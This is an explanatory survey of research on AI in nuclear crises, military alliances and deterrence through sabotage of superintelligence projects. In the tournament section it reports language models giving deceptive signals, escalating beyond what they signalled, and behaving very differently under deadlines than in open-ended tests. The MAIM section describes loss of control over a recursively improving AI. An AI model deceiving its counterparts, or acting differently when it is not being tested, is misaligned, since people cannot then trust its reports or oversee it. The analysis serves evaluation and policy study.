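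Schwartz and Horowitz still favor a binding ban on automated launch, which each signatory would also write into its own law. They concede that verifying it might be impossible, but think a formal promise would make the consequences of cheating worse. This modest form of tying hands would work best in countries where courts, legislators or journalists could discover a violation. It would do less to restrain an autocrat who had decided to automate a threat. Such a threat works only if others know about it, so by announcing it he would already have accepted the consequences of breaking the ban.

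## How do language models behave in simulated nuclear crises?

The pledges of human control still allow AI to write much of what a leader reads in a crisis. Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, suit that work because they can summarize reports and draft options in ordinary prose. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) gives the example of a staff officer at the US European Command who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter an attack. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that such models are already entering American defense and diplomatic work.

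Researchers use simulated nuclear crises to study what language models would advise, because there is almost no historical evidence. Military planners have also long used wargames to study events too rare to supply much data.

### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in simulations where one model ran eight invented nations that interacted for 14 simulated days. Each nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in about 0.1 to 0.2 percent of their actions, sometimes in a scenario that began without any conflict. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training used them in about 7 percent. All five models built up their armed forces, although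 they could have disarmed.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts. The experts, in 48 teams, advised a president during an imagined crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The models played the same game, which had no nuclear options. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on ten, and GPT-4o on nine, so the more advanced models resembled the experts less on this measure.

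The models also simulated each team's discussion, but their imaginary advisers hardly ever disagreed. Describing the advisers as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The lack of disagreement is a serious weakness in a substitute for human advisers, who can talk each other out of a bad idea, as Kennedy's advisers did during the Cuban missile crisis.

### Payne's tournament

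In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set newer models against each other in a longer game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army. The models played 21 games with a total of 329 turns, including one game for each model against a copy of itself.

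Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Any action at the nuclear level carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that made it more extreme, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

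| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wins against other models, no deadline** | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| **Wins against other models, with a deadline** | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| **Games in which it reached the level of a limited nuclear strike** | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| **Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war** | 0% | 14%, by accident | 7% |
| **Actions that matched its public signal** | 72% | 75% | 50% |

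In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher. This count may overstate nuclear use, because two of the steps above that level are threats rather than attacks. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Twice, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and an accident escalated it to all-out war. The third time, Gemini chose all-out war on the fourth turn. According to the briefing for that scenario, the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would be annihilated.

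No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 percent of choices. The rules probably explain much of the lack of concessions, which Payne calls puzzling and somewhat alarming. A side that acted more mildly than its opponent lost territory, and the only reward for a concession was lighter military losses.

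The rules for winning also treated nuclear war as a disaster only if both sides launched all-out attacks in the same turn. In the earlier brinkmanship model, a state would accept any risk of disaster if disaster was no worse for it than conceding. By that standard the language models showed some restraint, since only one of them ever chose the most destructive action, and only once.

#### Deception and deadlines

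Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation. At higher levels it escalated further than it had signaled in 60 to 70 percent of cases, far too often for accidents to be the main reason. Payne sees this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. But under the detailed rules, a player saw its opponent's signal only on the next turn, together with the opponent's action. A false signal could therefore affect a player's reputation, but could not mislead the opponent about the move it described. In one attack, GPT-5.2 chose exactly the level it had signaled and an accident turned the attack into all-out war, yet Payne presents it as a surprise made possible by the model's reputation for restraint.

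GPT-5.2's behavior differed more between games with and without a deadline than any other model's. It reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in one of six open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline. A safety test that used only open-ended games would have made it look far more cautious than it was under a deadline. As Payne acknowledges, the deadline may not have been the only cause, because the games with a deadline also had different stories. In one, the players were told that defeat would mean the end of their government and that "all options must be considered".

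#### Credibility and threats

Payne also reports that high mutual credibility sped up conflict instead of deterring it. The evidence is three games in which models played copies of themselves. The two Claude players found each other highly credible, reached the nuclear level on turn 4, and finished their game on turn 7. The two GPT-5.2 players also found each other credible, but their game ran for the full 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signaling. The two Gemini players distrusted each other and reached the nuclear level on the first turn. Only the Claude game supports the finding. The other two are evidence against it, and the three games are hard to compare because each pair played a different scenario.

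Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions, so Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred them. The figure means little without the de-escalation rate after milder actions for comparison, because the rules penalized a player for de-escalating no matter what its opponent had done.

### The alliance scenario

One of Payne's scenarios, used in three games, concerns alliance credibility. In the briefing, a leader learns that three allies are watching a territorial dispute as a test of resolve, that the allies will reconsider their security commitments if the leader backs down, and that other partners will then defect to the rival.

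| Players | Most extreme action | Length |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude and Gemini** | Threat to attack major cities | 16 turns |
| **GPT-5.2 and Claude** | Nuclear attack on a military base in the opponent's homeland | 19 turns |
| **Two copies of GPT-5.2** | Announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration | 40 turns |

The same briefing led to very different crises depending on which models played. But we can learn little about extended deterrence from these games, because neither leader is defending an ally. The scenario includes the allies' fear of abandonment but not their fear of entrapment. The allies take no part in the games, so they cannot ask to be consulted, refuse the use of their bases, or object that their patron is about to start a nuclear war on their behalf.

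The briefing also tells the models that allies will judge the leader by any retreat. This assumes that a state's record matters, which Press and his critics dispute. In the simple model of a guarantee, it makes *a*, the cost of breaking a promise, very high from the start. Yet no rule made allies defect. In the game between the two copies of GPT-5.2, one side slowly lost a little ground over 40 turns. Real allies might have preferred that to a nuclear exchange, especially if they lived near the fighting. Payne leaves extended deterrence and crises with more than two parties to future work.

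### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues tested models on single decisions instead of whole games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and 25 each about arms control, stopping another state's nuclear program, and building nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences to some versions. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 responses.

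In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

| Model | Nuclear threat or use | Nuclear use alone | Prompts with the same answer in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ERNIE 4.5** | 8% | 0.7% | 49% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 10% | 0.7% | 36% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 10% | 0% | 47% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 13% | 1.9% | 72% |
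| **GPT-5.2** | 15% | under 0.01% | 47% |
| **Qwen3** | 16% | 0.9% | 37% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 20% | 0.8% | 25% |
| **GLM-4.7** | 23% | 1.0% | 31% |

Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats, and every model recommended no escalation more often than any other option.

Across all models, the answer was the same in all five runs for only 43 percent of escalation prompts. This is a demanding test, because a model with an 80 percent chance of giving its usual answer would give it in all five runs only about a third of the time. More worryingly, on 24 percent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be different. Consistency also doesn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and recommended nuclear use most often.

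#### Which country is asking

The models recommended nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan, 17 percent for Russia and for France, and 10 percent for the United States. GLM's rate was 55 percent for North Korea and 13 percent for the United States. Some of this variation may be sensible because countries have different doctrines, and Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The models may also have learned an exaggerated picture of North Korea from their training data. The benchmark cannot separate the two explanations. The difference matters if an American planner asks a model to play the North Korean side, because an exaggerated picture of the enemy would make an ambiguous warning look more like an attack.

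Adding sentences to the prompt had smaller effects. In one version, two added sentences described the situation as a threat to the state's survival and a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This raised the rate of nuclear options by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no clear effect on the other five models. The two sentences always appeared together, so their separate effects are unknown.

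The scenarios leave out today's alliances so that any country can fill any role, but alliances still appeared in some of the models' reasoning. When asked whether Japan should build nuclear weapons, ERNIE advised against it partly because the American nuclear umbrella already protected the country. All eight models advised against building a bomb at least 99 percent of the time. They did so even for South Korea, where a majority of the public supports a national arsenal if the threat from the North persists. The prompts may have encouraged this answer, because each included the view of a domestic official. In the published example, the official said a bomb would violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

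### How much depends on the wording and the rules?

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models, some newer than Payne's, make one decision in a game. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country facing a rival that could not retaliate. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win, and a nuclear launch guaranteed victory. In the version where the country was already far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate varied with the language used, even though the strategic situation was identical. It launched in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the English prompt also told it to do all its reasoning in English, the rate rose to 93 percent. When the English prompt told it to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 percent.

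Elbaum and Panter found that wording could also make a model escalate less. They repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral-7B, and added fewer than 50 words asking it to think about de-escalation. Its average escalation score fell by 57 percent. Reducing the randomness of its answers lowered the score by up to 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But the same sensitivity to wording could make a model escalate more, perhaps without the user noticing. The score also did not measure whether a nation achieved its aims, so a model that conceded everything would have earned a very good score.

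GPT-5.2 appears in three of these studies, which makes the effect of the design easy to see.

| Test | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| **Benchmark, escalation scenarios** | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers |
| **Payne, no deadline** | Reached the level of a limited strike in 1 of 6 games |
| **Payne, with a deadline** | Reached that level in 8 of 8 games |
| **Touchent, told to win against a rival that cannot retaliate** | 93 to 100 percent of runs |

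These results do not contradict each other, because each test gave the model a different problem. But anyone who saw only one of them would badly misjudge how the model behaves. Touchent also used the game format because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about launching a nuclear strike, so a real official might get a refusal instead of the advice recorded in the game.

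Multiple-choice questions can also hide the answers a model would otherwise give. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 percent of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 arms-control answers. All 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions, but the original options were only to cooperate or refuse. The benchmark's arms-control results are therefore less reliable than its escalation results.

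### Comparing the tournament with the benchmark

Both studies found that models differ from one another, that a model's choices depend heavily on the situation, and that models avoid all-out nuclear war much more often than they avoid nuclear threats. Models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games in one study and under 2 percent of answers in the other, but much of that gap comes from counting games instead of decisions. Of about 650 choices, Payne lists 28 (roughly 4 percent) that were at or above the level of a limited strike and were followed by another turn. Even if both players had also gone that far on the last turn of every game, the share would be under 11 percent, and some of those choices were threats rather than actual use.

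Comparing particular models is riskier. Claude looks aggressive in the tournament and cautious in the benchmark, but the two studies tested different versions of Claude, and only the tournament rewarded a player for escalating further than its opponent.

Neither study had human players. Payne calls the models' use of nuclear weapons remarkably high by historical standards, but this compares moves in a game with real decisions that could have killed millions of people. Human experts playing by the same rules might also have used nuclear weapons often. Lamparth and colleagues' study had human players but no nuclear options, so none of these studies shows whether language models are more likely than people to use nuclear weapons.

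Developers have since released newer models, and readers should not apply these exact rates to them or assume that newer models are more restrained. In Touchent's evenly balanced scenario in English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same generation, launched 93 percent of the time. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the exact system that officials will use, with its own instructions, documents and tools. It would also help to ask the system each question several times, in different words, and show officials the whole range of answers, because a model that recommends a nuclear threat in two runs out of five can use equally confident wording in all five.

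## Does military AI make alliances harder to run?

Governments in an alliance have to agree on what is happening and what to do about it, and they may have different software, data and attitudes to AI. Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI would strain this process. He wrote before language models had reached military staffs, so later events can test his argument.

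### Lin-Greenberg's argument

AI could widen the gap between strong and weak allies. In NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, many members had few precision-guided weapons, so a handful of countries did most of the bombing. If AI becomes as necessary as those weapons were, allies without it would contribute less, which would worsen old disputes over burden-sharing.

Allies may also be reluctant to share the data that AI needs. They usually exchange finished intelligence, such as briefings that leave out how the information was collected. But software that recognizes missile launchers needs many raw images, which can reveal how good a country's satellites are. An enemy could also mislead every ally that uses the pooled data by slipping false images into the least protected member's files.

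If AI makes warfare faster, allies would have less time to agree on a response, a problem NATO has faced before. Until 1978, NATO analysts thought the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact needed 30 days to prepare an invasion, which would give allied leaders a week to choose a response. Soviet modernization cut the estimated preparation time to 14 days and the time for a decision to four. NATO then let senior commanders order some defensive measures without waiting for politicians. Lin-Greenberg thinks delegating authority in a similar way could help with AI, but warns that junior commanders might use force in ways their governments do not want.

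Allies may trust the same AI system to different degrees, especially if it cannot explain its conclusions. In a 2018 survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 13 percent of respondents in Japan said they trusted AI, compared with 25 percent in the United States and 43 percent in Turkey. One government might act on an AI warning while another waited for confirmation. During a crisis, an enemy could also spread fears of abandonment with a fake video of an allied leader questioning the alliance.

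### What has happened since

Weaker allies can now buy much of the AI they lack, but this makes them more dependent on the seller. NATO has acquired a version of Maven, the American company Palantir's system for combining intelligence and helping choose targets. Ariga (2026), in *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart*, argues that allies who build around American systems also come to depend on American software updates and technical standards. European operators of the F-35 fighter already worry that Washington could ground their aircraft by withholding updates. Lin-Greenberg expected allies without AI to become less useful to the alliance. Buying American systems may prevent that while making these allies less independent of the United States.

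Allies still have difficulty sharing data. In 2024, CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* described incompatible systems as a basic obstacle and noted that NATO cannot enforce AI standards on its members.

The disinformation argument is harder to judge, because leaders' real statements have also damaged trust. In March 2026, President Trump said the United States would not be there to help European allies in the future (Kent 2026, *Trump lashes out at Europe*). A fake video with the same message would have done little further damage. A fake video might do more harm in a fast crisis, when allies could not check whether it was real.

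### Does using AI make a clash escalate?

*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a 2026 study by the Atlantic Council with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, examined how enemies might attack the alliance's AI and how a conflict could then escalate. The researchers reviewed technical trends, interviewed experts, held a closed workshop in Washington and worked through scenarios.

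In one exercise, participants ranked possible responses to an imaginary attack on the Baltic region by large numbers of AI-enabled drones. Diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, came first, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. Participants thought that disabling the drones with the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion would be highly escalatory and politically unacceptable for NATO.

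The study concludes that the target, the physical damage and the casualties drive escalation, and that using AI does not by itself make nuclear use more likely. This is plausible, since a government that has lost a hundred soldiers will probably care more about their deaths than about the software in the drones. But the evidence consists of expert judgments about a hypothetical attack. The ranking is also hard to interpret, because the study says participants ranked the responses by how escalatory they seemed but then describes some as "preferred", and participants can dislike a response because they think it would not work, not because it seems escalatory.

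AI could still cause escalation indirectly. According to the study, AI's speed and opacity leave more room for mistakes, and complex systems make it hard to tell enemy interference from a malfunction. Suppose a Russian drone hits an Estonian barracks and Moscow blames a software fault. The allies might disagree about whether the strike was a deliberate attack.

### South Korea: faster decisions and less time to consult

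South Korea has strong reasons to want faster decisions. North Korea is close, and its missiles are improving. Choi (2026), in *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, describes a three-part defense plan. The "Kill Chain" would find and strike North Korean missiles, preferably before launch. Missile defenses would intercept those that got through, and a large missile strike would punish the attack. South Korea wants to use AI throughout the plan to identify launchers, predict missile paths and assess damage.

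If the technology works, it should strengthen deterrence by both denial and punishment, because North Korea would expect fewer missiles to reach their targets and would be more certain of retaliation.

Choi warns that faster decisions could also start a war sooner and leave less time to communicate with the adversary. Seoul would need that same time to consult Washington, which would almost certainly be involved in a war in Korea. AI could lengthen or shorten the time for consultation, as an invented example shows. Suppose a North Korean launcher is visible for 30 minutes before it fires, and analysts need 20 minutes to identify it. The allies then have 10 minutes to talk. If AI cuts the analysis to 5 minutes, they have 25. But if North Korea then learns to fire within 12 minutes, they have only 7, less than the original 10.

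South Korea could also use the time it saves to strike sooner instead of consulting. It will probably use at least some of it that way, because one of the Kill Chain's goals is to shorten the time needed to decide on a strike. Seoul will also have more authority over such decisions. It aims to take over wartime operational control from the United States in 2028, and to have an AI-assisted version of the allies' joint command system working by 2029.

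North Korea may fire early if it believes AI can find its missiles. Choi adds that networked systems are vulnerable to electronic attack. If North Korea jammed an important hub and intended nothing more, South Korea or the United States might think it was trying to disable their whole command system, and so respond more forcefully.

Choi therefore wants the two allies to agree on safeguards for AI in their combined command. They could, for example, decide in advance which warnings would justify a strike and which would require a call to Washington. But Reiter found with alliance treaties that governments dislike committing themselves to fight in circumstances they cannot foresee. An American president may likewise not want to approve a strike before knowing what the crisis looks like.

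### What would allied publics accept?

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: the United States, China, Taiwan and six European members of NATO. Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate six military uses of AI, ranging from satellite image analysis to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

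The autonomous defense system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. People who thought AI benefits society were much more favorable to military AI. People more willing to use military force were also more favorable, but by a smaller margin. Outside the United States, trust in Washington was clearly linked to support only in Britain, where moving from the lowest to the highest level of trust predicted a rise of only about a quarter of a point.

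These results suggest that European governments could join the United States in using AI for intelligence and planning, but will meet more resistance over weapons that fire on their own. They are weaker evidence about consent inside an alliance, because the questions were about "the military" in general. Someone who wants their own army to use AI may still object to an ally using it to choose targets for bombers based nearby.

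The survey also did not cover Japan or South Korea. Lin-Greenberg cites an older survey in which 74 percent of South Koreans and 72 percent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons. Germans may have given milder answers in 2026 partly because the newer survey described a defensive system. Jungherr and his co-authors ran that survey in January 2026, a month before a war that made the risks of AI-supported targeting much more visible.

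### AI in the war on Iran

The United States used Maven on a large scale in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications, then suggested which unit should strike a target and with what weapon. The system included Anthropic's Claude model, which helped commanders list and rank targets. The White House said American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Their commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said humans would always make the final decision.

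On the first day, a missile strike destroyed a primary school in Minab. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them schoolchildren. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces were responsible and that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon had published no findings by mid-September, and in October, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), officials were holding the Pentagon's nearly finished report until after the November elections. Most accounts of the cause therefore come from unnamed officials.

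| Question | What is known |
|---|---|
| **Did the United States use AI to help select targets in Iran?** | Yes, according to senior American officials speaking publicly |
| **Did American forces hit the school?** | UN investigators think so, and officials say an initial American inquiry reached the same conclusion |
| **Why did they treat it as a military site?** | Officials blame outdated intelligence, because the school had once been part of a naval base |
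| **Did people rely too heavily on AI?** | Some officials say so, but Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault |
| **Did AI put the school on the target list?** | Accounts conflict, and nothing made public settles the question |

Officials' explanations have also changed. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and suspected ordinary human error. By September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials were telling Bloomberg that some staff had expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence, which is a form of automation bias. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites sources who told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform contained warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored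 them to save time. Both accounts could be true if the warnings came from a different part of the system. They call for different remedies, though, because better software would help staff who received no warning but not officials who ignored one.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* says an American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. If one country's military could lose track of such a fact without an enemy poisoning its data, an alliance with dozens of separate databases could do so more easily.

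### What could allies know or refuse?

Israel was closely involved in planning the war, and its intelligence supplied many of the targets. Yet two Israeli officials said the Americans had not checked the Minab target with the Israeli military, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Sharing intelligence evidently did not give Israel a chance to review every strike.

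European allies knew less but could refuse access to their territory. The Irish Times' *Nato split over US access to European bases* (2026) reports that Spain barred operations linked to the war from its bases and airspace. Britain first refused to let its bases be used for strikes, then within 24 hours allowed their use for "limited defensive purposes". Italy turned away military aircraft that wanted to land in Sicily. According to Italian state television, the United States had told Italy of the plan when the planes were already in the air.

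These governments objected mainly to the war's legality, not to AI, and faster software does not explain why Washington failed to consult them before the war. But AI makes limited permission harder to enforce. A government that allows only defensive missions has to know what each aircraft will attack, and those targets may change after takeoff if a system can produce new target lists within minutes. Refusing all use of a base is easier to enforce but risks a quarrel with the patron. Trump threatened to punish unhelpful allies, and diplomats from other NATO countries complained that the refusals undermined their efforts to keep American troops in Europe. The quarrel with Spain did not end the relationship. *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain* (Altman and Trevithick, 2026) reports that by August the United States was expanding its bomber facilities at Morón, one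 of the Spanish bases it had been unable to use against Iran.

Private companies also affected what allies could see and use. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the American firm Planet Labs withheld satellite images of the region during the war at the White House's request. Allies without their own satellites lost a way to check American accounts of the damage. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a security risk because the company refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Gupta points out that Anthropic could challenge the decision in an American court, while a foreign military would have no similar protection if Washington pressed a supplier to cut it off. The case is indirect evidence about alliances, since the dispute was between a company and its own government, and no ally lost its military AI as a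 result.

### Common rules and the American approach

Ariga distinguishes two approaches to military AI. One is to field new systems before competitors do, and the other is to put legal reviews, human oversight and shared rules in place first. The Pentagon takes the first approach in its 2026 AI strategy. It calls for the military to deploy frontier models within 30 days of their public release and says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

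Many allies favor the second approach, at least in public. In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for the use of AI, including lawfulness, reliability and traceability. The Netherlands and South Korea have led international summits on responsible military AI. More than 60 countries endorsed the results in both 2023 and 2024, but only 35 of the 85 countries attending did so in February 2026. The United States and China did not.

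The two approaches conflict most when allies share software. Suppose the United States fields a new model after 30 days, but an ally's legal review takes six months. The ally can either use an older version, which may not work well with American systems, or accept a model it has not reviewed. Ariga warns that allies could end up using systems that have not passed the safeguards they publicly support.

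Ariga proposes that allies use their leverage over the United States, which relies on Dutch chip-making equipment and on Japanese and South Korean industry. It has brought such countries together in Pax Silica, a partnership on AI and chip supply chains, whose members could make common testing and incident reporting a condition of joint projects. This is more practical than waiting for a treaty, but Japan and South Korea also depend on American protection, so they may hesitate to withhold cooperation on chips.

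### Does AI change trust in a guarantee?

Lin-Greenberg left open whether AI would make allies easier or harder to reassure. In the simple model of a guarantee, AI could make the patron's promise more believable by reducing its casualties and so lowering *K*, its cost of fighting. But if drones replaced American soldiers on an ally's border, they would probably be a weaker tripwire, because an attack on the drones would kill no Americans.

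The evidence from 2026 does not settle the question. Jungherr and his co-authors tested whether trust in the United States predicts support for military AI, not whether military AI changes that trust. The war on Iran damaged relations between allies, mostly through disputes over its legality and the use of bases, so any effect of AI is hard to isolate. The South Korean experiments are more relevant because they found that unilateral American strikes made the United States seem a much less credible ally than joint strikes did. AI could have a similar effect if it led a patron to act before consulting its allies, but the participants read nothing about AI.

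Researchers could test this directly by giving officials in allied countries the same crisis scenario and the same American promise, then varying whether AI produced the American assessment and whether the officials' government had time to question it. They would need to ask both whether the officials expected the United States to fight and whether the officials wanted it to. If Sukin is right about South Korea, faster decisions supported by AI could make an ally more confident that its patron would act and also more afraid of what it would do.

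## Can threats of sabotage deter a race to superintelligence?

States could also threaten each other over AI itself, not just use it in other disputes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would sabotage any aggressive bid for AI dominance before it succeeded. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the standoff between nuclear powers that both have a second-strike capability.

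Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone plans for it, and they recommend that governments turn those threats into a stable form of deterrence. A reader could accept the forecast and still reject the recommendation.

### The argument and the ladder

A state that alone had superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals as completely as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Hendrycks and colleagues think the most likely route to such power is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. A country that started one first could turn a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. A promise from Washington to use its superintelligence peacefully would not make Russia feel safe. A recursion could also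 end with nobody in control of the AI, which would endanger everyone.

Rivals would probably notice a project to build superintelligence and be able to disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier AI needs data centers so large and hot that companies cannot easily put them underground. Most AI companies also have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government that knows this should see little point in a bid for dominance.

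Under the proposals, a worried state would escalate from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers, and in the worst case to wider hostilities. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a longer list that includes killing AI researchers and, as the most extreme step, nuclear explosions high above the United States to destroy electronics. Delaney thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

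Without agreed limits, frightened states might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, keep discussing which activities they consider intolerable, and avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. Later, governments could let each other inspect data centers and check where chips are. Delaney notes that anyone who favors MAIM should also want data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

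### Threats to prevent and threats to retaliate

MAIM borrows its name from nuclear deterrence but differs from it on most points that matter.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **What the target would lose** | Its cities and perhaps its existence | An AI project, or time |
| **When the threatener acts** | After an attack | Before the project succeeds |
| **Red line** | A nuclear strike, which is a distinct event | An intelligence recursion, which could begin gradually |
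| **What rivals can observe** | Tests, missiles and bombers | Buildings and power use, but not easily what the software can do |
| **How long the damage lasts** | Generations | Perhaps months or years, since knowledge survives |
| **Who must hold back** | Governments | Governments and private companies |
| **Spread** | Slow, because bomb material is hard to make | Faster, as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed |

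The difference in timing matters most. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to explain why a threat to retaliate would fail in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks as well as people. In a nuclear standoff, let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal. Success is worth V, failure brings destruction D, and the attempt itself costs I. Striking first is worthwhile only if

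V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If D is 1,000, I is 10 and π is 50 percent, the prize must be worth more than 1,020. If the enemy hides its weapons well enough to cut π to 10 percent, the prize must be worth more than 9,100. A state that waits is safe in this case, but in the AGI race waiting is dangerous, because the loser could not retaliate against the winner and would also suffer if the winner lost control of its AI. A threat that takes effect only after someone has won is therefore worthless.

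Under MAIM, rivals avoid this problem by acting early, but a threat to prevent something can deter less than a threat to punish it, because the state has less to lose. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 10. If rivals could answer success with a nuclear attack that does 1,000 of damage, the state should hold back if it sees more than a 9 percent chance of an attack. If they can only wreck the project, the state risks only the 10, so it should hold back only if sabotage is more than 90 percent likely to succeed. Even if sabotage did another 20 of damage, for example by causing blackouts, the threshold would be 75 percent.

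MAIM is thus mostly deterrence by denial. The threat of sabotage is easier to believe than the threat of nuclear retaliation, because sabotaging a rival in time may save the state that does it, while retaliation comes too late to save anyone. But sabotage must also work far more reliably than nuclear retaliation. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side would gain by changing its own choice alone. That claim is too broad, because restraint is an equilibrium in this example once sabotage is reliable enough, though it is doubtful whether it would be.

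### Would a lead be decisive?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney questioned whether one country could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China seemed to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most frontier AI companies plan to start a recursion, which could turn those months into an enormous gap.

Nuclear weapons make the advantage harder to achieve. Delaney expects that even an early superintelligence would probably fail to disable every warhead, because a state can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks. Dozens of warheads might survive. Iskander Rehman, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, adds that AI could help a state hide its own submarines and missile launchers, for example with underwater drones that imitate a submarine, as well as find an enemy's. He also cites research showing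 that general-purpose technologies such as electricity took years or decades to change economies and armies.

Deterrence depends more on what leaders believe than on who is right. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. The reply about recursion is good enough to make this fear reasonable. But if the Chinese government were confident that its warheads would survive, it would have less reason to risk a war now. It might still want to stop an American project that looked likely to escape control, so the premise does not depend entirely on fear of American dominance.

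### Could rivals see it coming?

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Some American officials still did not want to believe the evidence. Rehman expects no comparable way to detect superintelligence. Experts may take a long time to agree that it exists, and the surprise at the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap models suggests that governments already misjudge each other's progress.

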